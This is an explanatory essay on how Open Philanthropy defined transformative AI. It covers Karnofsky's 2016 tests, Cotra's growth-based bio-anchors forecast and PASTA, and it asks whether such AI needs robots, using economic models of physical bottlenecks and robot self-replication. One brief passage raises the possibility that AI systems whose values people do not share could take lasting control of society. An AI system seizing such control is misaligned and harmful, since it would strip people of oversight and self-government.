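# Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI and why it does not require robots

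## Karnofsky's 2016 definition: judging AI by its effect on the world

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative artificial intelligence (transformative AI) as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He defined it by its effect on the world, whereas most rival terms compare AI's abilities with a person's. The best known of these is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Cognitive tasks consist of thinking and communicating, and need no bodily action beyond using a computer.

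A definition based on AI's effect lists no required abilities, so it does not require embodiment, meaning a physical body, such as a robot, through which an AI system acts. Whether AI could have so large an effect without such bodies is a separate, factual question.

### Why a grantmaker wanted the term

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017, *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving*) and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. It still uses the term "transformative AI". Arizona State University's *Funding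 Opportunity* (2026) publicised its $10–30 million call for proposals on global health "in an Era of Transformative AI".

The organisation compares causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance means how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. For any cause, Karnofsky wanted to know the highest imaginable impact, even if it was unlikely. In US policy, staff had considered changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he set a higher standard and asked whether its impact could compare with that of the most significant developments in history. His examples were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

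He saw two ways AI might match them. AI systems could become broad enough to outperform people in many jobs, which would transform the economy. Or they could contribute so much to science or engineering that some other powerful technology arrived much sooner than anyone expected.

Open Philanthropy's first overview of the cause, now on the web as Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described the problem in terms of algorithms that could efficiently do many, perhaps all, human cognitive tasks. Karnofsky's 2016 post shifted the emphasis from the tasks AI could do to its effect on the world.

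### The two definitions

Karnofsky's short definition, which he called rough and conceptual, is AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either of the two revolutions. Because this leaves so much open, he added a detailed definition. AI is transformative under the detailed definition if it meets any one of three tests:

- Science: AI systems could fulfil every necessary function of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
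- Jobs and wages: AI systems could perform, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of total world wages, or both.
- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, but Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too. The science test and the AI-centred technology test both mention the transition, so an observer could check them only after it had happened. The jobs-and-wages test concerns capability and cost, so an observer could in principle check it as soon as the systems existed.

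### What the tests require of a body

On a strict reading, the science test includes physical laboratory work. Much of experimental science is manual work, such as preparing samples and running and repairing instruments. A technician who carries out an AI system's instructions is human help, so a system that passed the test would need machinery to do the technician's job. Karnofsky's examples of research tasks support this reading. In a later passage on how many separate breakthroughs AI might need, he lists manipulating objects alongside designing experiments and writing good expositions.

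However, how much handwork is "necessary" depends on the technology. Karnofsky's list of potentially transformative developments includes the ability to modify the human body and brain, very cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing, all of which seem to require physical experiments. The list also includes progress in social science, which needs far fewer. He explained that he emphasised unaided research to distinguish such systems from the AI of 2016. He did not predict that scientists would stop doing laboratory work, and he thought people and AI together might work faster than AI alone. The test concerns what the systems could do, so the presence of human technicians would not disqualify them.

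A measure that counts jobs includes a great deal of physical work. The International Labour Organization (ILO) broke down world employment in 2023 by occupation in its *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025). Skilled farm, forestry and fishery workers and people in elementary occupations, such as labouring and cleaning, made up 40.2 per cent. Clerks, service and sales workers, craft workers and machine operators made up 39.7 per cent, and managers, professionals and technicians made up the remaining 20.1 per cent. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, counted 916 million people in agriculture alone, or 26.1 per cent of all employment.

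Research from the Covid-19 pandemic gives a rough idea of how much work needs only a computer. ILO researchers asked labour-market experts which occupations people could do from home. From the answers, they estimated that close to 18 per cent of the world's workers could work from home, and around 30 per cent in North America and Western Europe, VoxEU reported. This is a loose measure of cognitive work, because some people do handwork at home and some office workers lack the broadband to work there. Karnofsky also counted only full-time jobs, which probably excludes many smallholders. But even the figure for rich regions is well short of half, so a system confined to a computer would almost certainly fail Karnofsky's test based on the number of jobs.

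Wages give a different picture because pay is so unequal. *Pay packet inequality growing worldwide, says new UN report*, from UN News, cited ILO data from 189 countries showing that about 300 million workers earned around $7,500 a month, while about 1.6 billion earned around $200. The better-paid group therefore received about $2.25 trillion a month and the other group about $0.32 trillion, or seven times as much for less than a fifth as many people. A strict count of wages also excludes workers who earn no wage. They are one worker in three, according to UN DESA's *Is wage inequality decreasing globally*, and many of them live in poor countries where farm work is common.

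An AI system that did only office work would therefore come much closer to half of world wages than to half of world jobs. These figures do not settle whether it would reach half of wages, since physical workers such as surgeons, pilots and electricians can also earn well. Either measure is enough, so a system could qualify on wages alone. The cost condition also favors office work, because software that replaced someone earning $7,500 a month could cost far more to buy and run than a robot that replaced someone earning $200.

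An AI system that passed the AI-centred technology test as an autonomous weapon would have a physical body, but it could be a drone or a missile and need not resemble a person. Karnofsky's surveillance example, AI that reduces the labour of interpreting large amounts of data, would need sensors and files but no limbs. He was not sure such AI would qualify, and thought the answer would depend on how events played out.

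Karnofsky himself draws none of these distinctions about bodies, and his post contains no argument about robots. In the footnoted version that Open Philanthropy published, the word appears only in the name of a company, Rethink Robotics, in a note on investment. He explicitly sets aside human-like consciousness and emotions, and he allows that transformative AI might lack "many abilities humans have", provided it can bring about major changes in the world. Manual dexterity is one such ability, but the reader has to infer this.

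*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post Karnofsky wrote the same month, mentions advances in robotics that could affect warfare and policing. He lists them among developments short of transformative AI, and adds that they could matter whether or not they turned out to be transformative. He also says AI might automate driving and some kinds of manufacturing. He evidently thought AI could do physical work, but he did not make that a condition for transformative AI.

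### Superintelligence, AGI and high-level machine intelligence

Karnofsky compared transformative AI with three other terms. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. AGI, in Wikipedia's then-current definition, is a machine that could succeed at any intellectual task a human can do. High-level machine intelligence is AI that performs as well as a typical person in most professions. The first two definitions cover only intellectual ability, but the third may well include manual work because it refers to "most professions".

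Karnofsky thought that anything fitting one of these descriptions would probably also pass the jobs-and-wages test. A footnote gives one exception, a system that cost more than human workers, which he considered minor because computing tends to get cheaper quickly. He overlooked another exception, a machine that could perform every intellectual task but had no hands. It could not do most of the world's jobs, though it might pass on wages. Perhaps he assumed that such a capable machine would soon design or operate whatever equipment it needed. That assumption is reasonable, but it needs an argument, which the post does not give.

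Karnofsky's definition deliberately allows AI to be transformative without being any of the three, because its impact might come from a few domains in which it did better than people. He imagines systems that analyse scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, or technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He does not list carrying out the experiments. If people did that work, such systems would fail the science test on a strict reading but could still satisfy the short definition. This is the closest the post comes to an example of transformative AI without a body, although he offered it to show that transformative AI could be narrow.

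Karnofsky gave two reasons for wanting the looser term. First, narrower systems might bring benefits and risks unlike those of superintelligence, and a funder should still consider them. Second, he put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and this estimate relied on there being many paths to it, some of which would not involve replicating most of what human brains do.

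### How large the effect must be

Three years later the organisation found that most people misread the short definition. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show how large a change the definition meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

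The measures come from *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a long study that Muehlhauser published on his own website with a warning that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's position. He tracked life expectancy, GDP per head, extreme poverty, energy capture per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. World GDP per head stayed between about $90 and $200, in 1990 international dollars, from ancient times until 1800, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Average life expectancy may have varied by about five years over the whole pre-industrial period, and it later peaked about 36 years above its pre-industrial high. Energy capture covers food, fuel and raw materials, so an effect of this size would have to appear in the physical economy at some point, whatever kind of machine caused it.

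In a footnote to the 2019 piece, Muehlhauser explained that developments in AI might "lock in" a transformative impact decades before most of it arrived. He suggested that the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when little of it had reached most people. On this view, an AI system could count as transformative before incomes or energy use had changed much, and before anyone had built the robots that the later stages might involve.

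### The objection that the definition is too vague

Karnofsky's definition does not specify what forecasters should watch for. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, compared four definitions of the term and judged such broad wording insufficient for forecasting. They credited Karnofsky with naming a historical comparison, whereas another author had written only of "radical changes". But they found it unclear what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution, or how advances in AI would produce such a change.

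They proposed using "transformative AI" for changes on the scale of a single general purpose technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, and "radically transformative AI" for changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which is what Karnofsky meant. They also proposed grading changes by how many areas of life they affect, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden the change is. Nuclear weapons abruptly and permanently changed conflict between great powers, but they affected far fewer parts of life than electricity did. If that grading is right, an autonomous weapon as momentous as the atomic bomb could still fall short of Karnofsky's standard, and the AI-centred technology test is harder to pass than it first appears.

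The main difficulty remains despite the split. As Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge, anyone who defines AI by its effects can only hypothesise in advance about which systems will qualify. They accept this because they expect a focus on impact to direct attention better than a focus on features such as generality or human-level capability. Karnofsky had already conceded that his definitions were vague, writing that the short one leaves "a great deal of room for judgment" and that the detailed one is "far from precise".

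A funder can accept this problem when deciding whether a cause is big enough to work on, but it is more serious for anyone trying to predict when transformative AI will arrive. When Ajeya Cotra tried to do so at Open Philanthropy in 2020, she used a rate of economic growth instead of the comparison with history.

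## Cotra's 2020 report: a growth rate and a remote worker

In her draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. To estimate when such software might arrive, she imagined a program that could do what a person can do from a computer, and asked when someone could afford to train it. Neither her definition nor this program requires a robot body.

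### Growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year

Cotra based the tenfold figure on the industrial revolution. Gross world product, the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year, grew by roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and roughly 1 per cent a year after 1850. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3 per cent a year, so another tenfold acceleration would bring growth to 20 or 30 per cent.

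An economy that grows at a constant yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives these results:

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (before 1700) | 693 | 1.01 times as large |
| 1% (after 1850) | 70 | 1.1 times |
| 3% (recent) | 23 | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times |

Cotra called this a very extreme standard. Most economists, she noted, consider even 6 per cent a year implausible in this century.

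In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she described two ways of reading the historical record. On one reading, the economy has moved through distinct modes of growth, from hunting to farming to industry, and AI might begin another, which she said might be "a purely digital economy". On the other, growth has accelerated fairly smoothly for millennia and ran above trend during the industrial revolution. Her passing remark about a digital economy suggests that she did not think of very fast growth mainly as more factories and more goods.

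### "Everywhere it was profitable"

The condition about profitable use makes the definition depend on what a system could do rather than on how people have used it. Cotra explained in the interview that she was asking when AI systems would exist that would cause the acceleration if their developers sold them in a free market. If the developers instead kept them for military advantage, the systems would still be transformative, although the growth might never appear in the statistics.

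Later writers sometimes dropped the condition. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* gives Cotra's definition as AI that "drives" gross world product to grow at about 20–30 per cent a year. That wording seems to require the growth to happen.

The condition doesn't specify how much new equipment to assume, but Cotra's timing limits it. Software that could run a robot factory is useful for that purpose only if someone has built the factory. If transformative AI arrived in a given year, Cotra expected the world economy to more than double within four years. Robots could contribute to that growth only if people and AI systems built them quickly. If the growth depended on robots that were ten years away, the software would not have been transformative when it first appeared.

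### The virtual human

A definition based on growth does not describe any particular program. Daniel Filan raised this problem when he interviewed Cotra for the podcast AXRP in 2021. She agreed it was a drawback and said Open Philanthropy's staff used more concrete pictures when thinking about strategy.

For the forecast, she pictured a single trained model with many copies working throughout the economy. She accepted that a collection of specialised programs might reach the threshold sooner. A shortage of training data might instead delay transformative AI, even after the computing power became affordable.

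Cotra judged how capable the model had to be by comparing it with a "virtual human", a program that can do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She believed such a program would be transformative, and told Filan that it seemed "sufficient if not quite necessary". The first transformative model might be better than people at some tasks and unable to do others, but she did not think a model far less capable than a person in many respects would be enough.

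Cotra's forecast does not require robots because its virtual human works "remotely" and needs to do only what a person can do through a computer. Karnofsky's 2016 test, which was based on jobs, included a great deal of manual work. Cotra's claim that many copies of such a worker would raise growth tenfold is empirical, and she did not argue for it in the interview. If a shortage of physical labour held the economy back, virtual humans could exist without meeting her definition. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* later modelled this possibility.

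A remote worker can still affect the physical world. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* points out that people already operate factories, drive vehicles and perform surgery remotely, and argues that an AI with suitable actuators, such as motors and mechanical arms, could do the same. A virtual human could also phone a technician and explain a repair. In either case, it would need someone else to provide the machines or do the manual work.

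The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a similar distinction in an online discussion. He had assumed that human-level AGI would need cheap, human-like bodies. He considered that definition relatively extreme and preferred to think about transformative AI, by which he meant AI with as much economic impact as a simulated human.

### What the brain comparison measures

Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power the model would need. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had studied how powerful a computer would have to be to run the brain's "software" at normal speed. His central estimate was about 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. It counts one to ten simple arithmetic operations each time a synapse, a connection between neurons, fires, which happens about once a second.

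She then made two adjustments, as she explained to Filan. She divided by about ten, because a transformative model would not need to be quite as powerful as a brain or do as many things. She also multiplied by about a hundred, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and records less detail. The result was a model about ten times the size of the brain.

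Cotra presented the first adjustment only as a rough allowance for lower power and generality, not as a way to account for the lack of a body. Her starting figure covers the whole brain, including the parts that control movement, which a remote worker's replacement could do without. She may therefore have budgeted for more computing than a purely remote worker needs.

In another part of the report, Cotra seems to have thought that a transformative model might need to control movement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes at length her passage on how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for training. She suggests there that halving the computation for a transformative model might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as "vision and language and motor control". But motor control is only one example in a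 discussion of computation, and the virtual human does not depend on it.

Training the model would take far more computation than running it. Cotra estimated the amount from several comparisons, which Epoch AI describes in a 2022 guide to the report. The lowest estimate, about 10^28 operations, was an adjusted figure for the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. The highest, about 10^41, was for all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which extrapolated from the training of existing AI models. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much developers would spend.

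These inputs do not include robots, factories or physical production, so the forecast date would have been the same even if progress in robotics had stopped in 2020.

Cotra's forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 (which Cotra rounded to 2050) and about 78 per cent by 2100. Strictly, these are dates by which someone could afford to train a transformative model. Marius Hobbhahn emphasises this point in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, and guessed that building the model and transforming the economy with it might take up to four more years. Epoch AI suspected that Cotra would have used the same brain comparisons under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. If so, the date depends much more on those comparisons than on the growth rate in the definition.

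By October 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. She told the Future of Life Institute that she had done so mainly because she had lowered her standard for a transformative system. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. She now thought it might be enough to automate most of the programming and research that go into AI itself. If people needed another ten years of research to build an AI scientist, a system that made AI research ten times as fast would reduce that to one year.

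The new standard is even further from manual work than the old one. It is also less direct, because a system that only wrote AI software would not itself raise world growth tenfold. Cotra counted such a system as transformative because she expected it to lead quickly to systems that could.

The original median now looks much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra had expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year but which actually improved by about 200 per cent a year. That error concerns how soon a virtual human could exist, which is a separate question from whether a virtual human would be enough for tenfold growth.

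### Cotra on robots and slow experiments

Gus Docker, who interviewed Cotra for the Future of Life Institute, asked her how an AI scientist could have such a large effect within 20 years. He said it would need data from physical experiments and often approval from regulators, and that either could take years.

Cotra expected AI to go first into work with little regulation, such as programming, financial trading and virtual reality. She conceded that waiting for physical results in the sciences would be "very painful" for systems that thought much faster than people. She expected them to build accurate simulations, rule out most hypotheses before any experiment began, and run many experiments at once. Drug discovery would speed up even if trials on animals and people did not, because the candidates that reached the trials would be better.

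Her example was AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that learned to predict the shapes of proteins without handling anything physical. The example only partly supports her point, because AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had spent decades measuring in laboratories. In a field without such measurements, someone would have to make them first.

Docker then asked whether housing might stay much the same while everything digital advanced quickly. Cotra agreed that the digital world would move faster, but she thought one of the first jobs for AI scientists and engineers would be to design "better, smaller, cheaper robots", which would speed up manufacturing. She did not expect the physical world to lag by ten years or more.

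In this account, transformative AI leads to robots and does not require them beforehand. But a gap of just under ten years would be a problem for her definition. If tenfold growth depended on manufacturing, and manufacturing lagged by eight years, the economy would not double within four. Her answer fits the definition only if the gap is much shorter or if digital work alone can supply most of the growth. Her later milestone, self-sufficient AI, explicitly includes robots and factories, as she explains in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*.

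### PASTA: automating research

A year after Cotra's report, Karnofsky (2021) described the target differently in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. He introduced PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", to mean AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to avoid debates about AGI, and thought that "something narrower" would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

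The activities Karnofsky describes are desk work, although "all the human activities" would seem to include preparing samples and repairing instruments. In *Most Important Century*, which collects the series, he imagines training an AI on a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". The moves are downloading papers, taking notes, designing manufacturing processes and writing "designs and instructions for new experiments". He does not say who or what would carry out the instructions. His plain-language summary of Cotra's method, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives similar examples: learning science from textbooks, asking questions, doing analyses and writing papers.

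His explanation of why PASTA would matter also concerns thinking. He argued that a shortage of human minds limits innovation. AI systems that could think as well as scientists and copy themselves would remove that limit, and could then find ways to make more and better copies. He mentions robots in the chapter as a possible result of PASTA, warning that it could lead to bioweapons or "robot armies".

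Karnofsky's 2016 science test was also unclear about laboratory work. If PASTA covers only the thinking, it is close to Cotra's virtual human with a scientific career, and how fast it could advance chemistry or medicine would depend on how many people and machines were available to run its experiments.

### Can anyone credit growth to software?

One reader of Karnofsky's series objected that nobody could be confident that software had caused a tenfold acceleration. Many things contributed to the industrial revolution, and the same would probably be true of the next one. Suppose growth rose tenfold while software kept the same share of the economy. The software might have been essential, but so might several other things. Would the software count as transformative AI?

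A reasonable reply is that the definition concerns whether software caused the growth, not its share of it. The test is how fast the economy would have grown without the software. Several inputs can each be essential in this sense. If AI designed robots and the robots then built factories, growth would depend on both, and the software would still have caused the acceleration. So robots might be necessary for the growth without being part of the definition. However, nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without the software. Economists could estimate it, but they would probably disagree.

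The same reader objected, more seriously, that AI could change the world completely while growth stayed low. Even if growth stayed at 1 per cent a year for 150 years, society might end up under the lasting control of AI systems whose values its people did not share. Cotra's threshold would not count such AI as transformative. Karnofsky replied that a footnote in her report allows for AI that is transformative without producing the growth she describes. He also conceded that the term "transformative AI" was too vague to give to professional forecasters. Given the footnote, the growth rate is better understood as an indication of scale than as a strict test.

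Cotra's standard is useful as an indication of scale because it rules out weaker claims. The objector suggested that computers might already have matched the industrial revolution, since the world economy grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020 but only about threefold between 1760 and 1840. Those figures work out at about 4.3 and 1.4 per cent a year, a threefold difference that falls short of the tenfold difference Cotra requires.

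### The growth test in late 2026

AI now does a good deal of remote work, especially in software. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reported that in tests by the evaluation organisation METR, models were completing tasks that take people hours and were close to completing tasks that take a full day. By December, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

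The world economy is nonetheless growing by far less than 20 per cent a year. The models of 2026 would pass Cotra's test only if they could cause such growth but people had not yet used them widely enough for it to appear.

The condition about profitable use allows for that possibility. Firms need time to reorganise around a new technology, and some profitable uses have surely not been tried. Still, software spreads quickly when it makes money, so if these models could double the world economy within four years, growth should already be picking up sharply. More probably they are not yet virtual humans, because they do many of a remote worker's tasks but not the whole job as reliably as a person would. If so, nobody has built a full remote worker yet, and the lack of very fast growth in 2026 is no evidence against Cotra's belief that one would be enough.

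## Whether growth on that scale needs automated physical work

Software that replaced every remote worker might push world economic growth to 20 or 30 per cent a year for a few years without any robots. Growth could not stay that high unless the amount of physical work multiplied too, most likely through robots that build more robots.

The obstacle is a bottleneck, an input that limits total output no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. A million architects cannot build a house without bricks and someone to lay them. How much the bottleneck limits output depends on how far better thinking can make up for a lack of materials and physical labor.

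### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the world's output Y comes from cognitive work C and physical input P, which covers manual labour, machines and buildings. Both start at 1, and each earns half of all income:

Y = (0.5 C^r + 0.5 P^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If physical work became 1 per cent more expensive relative to cognitive work, the ratio of physical to cognitive work that firms use would fall by about s per cent. When s is 0, firms need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When s is 1 or more, enough cognitive work can make up for any shortage of physical work.

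If s is below 1, r is negative. In that case, if P stays at 1 while AI increases C without limit, C^r shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/r).

| s | r | Ceiling on output | Yearly growth if output reaches it in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.2 times | 2% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 7% |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times | 15% |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 16 times | 32% |

After that, growth stops. A fast enough doubling could still briefly bring growth close to Cotra's threshold, but the industrial revolution brought far more than one doubling.

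The higher ceilings are also hard to reach. With s at 0.8, output grows only 5.3-fold when cognitive work grows 100-fold, and 14-fold when cognitive work grows a million-fold.

If AI can do only remote jobs, an even split of income between cognitive and physical work overstates the share AI could take over. Ege Erdil, who wrote about AI timelines for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated that remote work earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide, in an economy of roughly $100 trillion. If cognitive work earns a fifth of income, output can rise to at most 1.25 times today's level when s is 0.5, and 2.4 times when s is 0.8.

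The ceiling rises in proportion to P. So once cognitive work is abundant, output grows only as fast as physical input does, or as fast as people and machines find ways to get more from that input.

### Why Davidson left physical tasks out

Tom Davidson built a limit of this kind into a forecasting model at Open Philanthropy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. The median across his simulations was about three years.

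He defined cognitive tasks broadly, as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this covers everything except the handwork, including looking at the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explained that AI without a body would automate what the brain does, but not physical labour, which would require robotics. He also trusted his forecasts of what AI could do more than his forecasts of its effect on the economy, because the economic forecasts required further guesses about how far regulation or a shortage of equipment and physical labour would slow things down.

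His model does include a shortage of machines. Machines perform a fixed share of tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. In the full report, he estimated that unlimited AI with no new machines would raise output about fourfold. In the summary, his estimate was about sixfold, which he called a "wild guess". The fourfold figure matches the third row of the table, because Davidson's best guess for how tasks substitute for one another corresponds to an r of −0.5. Over ten years, those gains would mean growth of 15 or 20 per cent a year.

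Even this may be too high for AI without robots. When Davidson estimated what automation would be worth, he treated all workers' pay as payment for cognitive tasks. He conceded in a footnote that this was a bit high, because many tasks include physical labour.

### Research that makes physical work more productive

AI could make the same workers and machines more productive by inventing better methods. This is how PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that automates research, would affect the economy. To keep growth at Cotra's threshold by this route alone, research would have to make physical work 20 to 30 per cent more productive every year.

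The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically. They write that automating research would speed up that change but "may not produce it in isolation".

There are also practical reasons for doubt. A better way of making steel raises output only after someone has built the mill. Some technologies may also have to wait until there is enough physical infrastructure to run the experiments needed to develop them. Davidson, by then at the research group Forethought, and Rose Hadshar made this second point in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note.

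### AI directing human hands

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise physical output first by telling people what to do. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch the job and give advice as it goes along. AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. They put the total gain at about tenfold, from three sources:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
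|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More manual workers, as office workers change jobs | about 2 times |

Studies of output within firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.

The total is probably too high, because good firms often have better machines and staff as well as better management. AI advice cannot supply the machines, and the first row already includes the effect of better staff. Faster work also requires more materials, so a bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks.

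Still, tenfold growth over ten years is 26 per cent a year, and even fivefold growth is 17 per cent. Growth of this kind is the strongest argument that Cotra's virtual human could be transformative without robots, because it needs only cognitive AI, cheap sensors and people willing to take instructions. But it would eventually end, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

### Robots that build robots

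Robots have no such limit if they can make more robots. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar used two methods to estimate that it could double in about one year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to about half the worth of its physical capital, so it could in principle reproduce that capital in two years. AI might cut this to a year or less by improving management.

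The other is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raised this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive to build quickly, then roughly halved it because AI would also replace the engineers and managers.

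Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed calculation in a series that grew out of a project Karnofsky initiated. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarises the results. Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US government's tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each one holds.

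In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he replaced workers in every industry with computing services, and added robots where the work was physical. He then looked for the fastest growth the whole system could sustain if it reinvested everything it made. In symbols, this is the largest g that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Per unit of output, A gives the materials and services each industry uses up, D the replacements for what wears out, and K the equipment and buildings it needs. Output left after the first two terms goes into new capacity.

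Physical output doubled every 1.2 years with plants running at emergency rates, and every nine months with plants running all 168 hours of the week. These figures allow for poorer ores and construction time. If people consumed part of the output, the doubling times rose to about 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively. Robots and computing made up a small part of the cost, so making both ten times as expensive had little effect on these results. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder let production methods adapt to machine workers and got doubling times of four to eight months.

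An automated economy could grow so much faster because the supply of workers would no longer limit how many factories are worth building. Binder says that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most investment replaces worn-out equipment.

Binder measured physical output and chose not to convert it into GDP, because automation would change the prices that any conversion relies on. Cotra's threshold is based on gross world product. If manufactured goods became almost free while human services stayed expensive, gross world product could grow far more slowly than the output of steel and machinery. But physical output that doubles every year grows by 100 per cent, several times the rate Cotra required, so gross world product could grow much more slowly and still meet her threshold.

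### Which tasks need a body

Binder assumes in his calculation that machines can do the work. To check this, he broke down the jobs that a self-copying economy would need. It would make machinery, materials and energy, so it could do without waiters, teachers and lawyers. More than half of the remaining work was unnecessary or could be done remotely, such as paperwork and coordination. Another 6 per cent was operating machines such as cars and cranes, and 8 per cent was perception, such as reading instruments and inspecting parts. The last 33 per cent needed movement and manual dexterity.

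The remote share is higher than the ILO researchers' estimate that 18 per cent of workers could work from home, at least partly because Binder divided jobs into tasks. A plant supervisor's paperwork therefore counts as remote even if the supervisor has to be on site.

About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit a robot. Roughly a third is outdoors. The rest is maintenance and repair, which is harder because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. Binder pointed out that people can weld and farm with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He guessed that today's hardware couldn't do only a few per cent of tasks, mainly working by feel in hidden places and routing floppy cables.

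People could do those tasks. If humans still had to handle one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and the economy could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

Binder's case is weaker for construction, where he admits he did not grade the tasks one by one. According to Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works*, today's robots are also not yet reliable enough for widespread commercial use on the harder tasks it examined. Binder blames the software, and argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have the real-time control and spatial reasoning to run a robot. This is probably right if "every remote job" includes flying drones and operating cranes from a distance. It is less clear for a system that can only write programs and papers, though such a system might still replace a large part of the remote workforce.

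### How long a shortage of robots would last

Even with suitable AI and good designs, the world would start with very few robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder modelled the change from today's economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but too little machinery and metal for rapid growth. He required that living standards not fall in the model and used energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size.

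With half of output saved and an average construction delay of six months, energy production doubled in 4.3 years (about 17 per cent growth a year) and doubled again in another 2.3 years (about 35 per cent a year). The shortage delays growth without preventing it, because each round of investment adds capacity for making machines. Binder expects the design work to add little to the delay. Engineers could improve the robots while the factories were being built, and the AI systems operating the robots could report problems.

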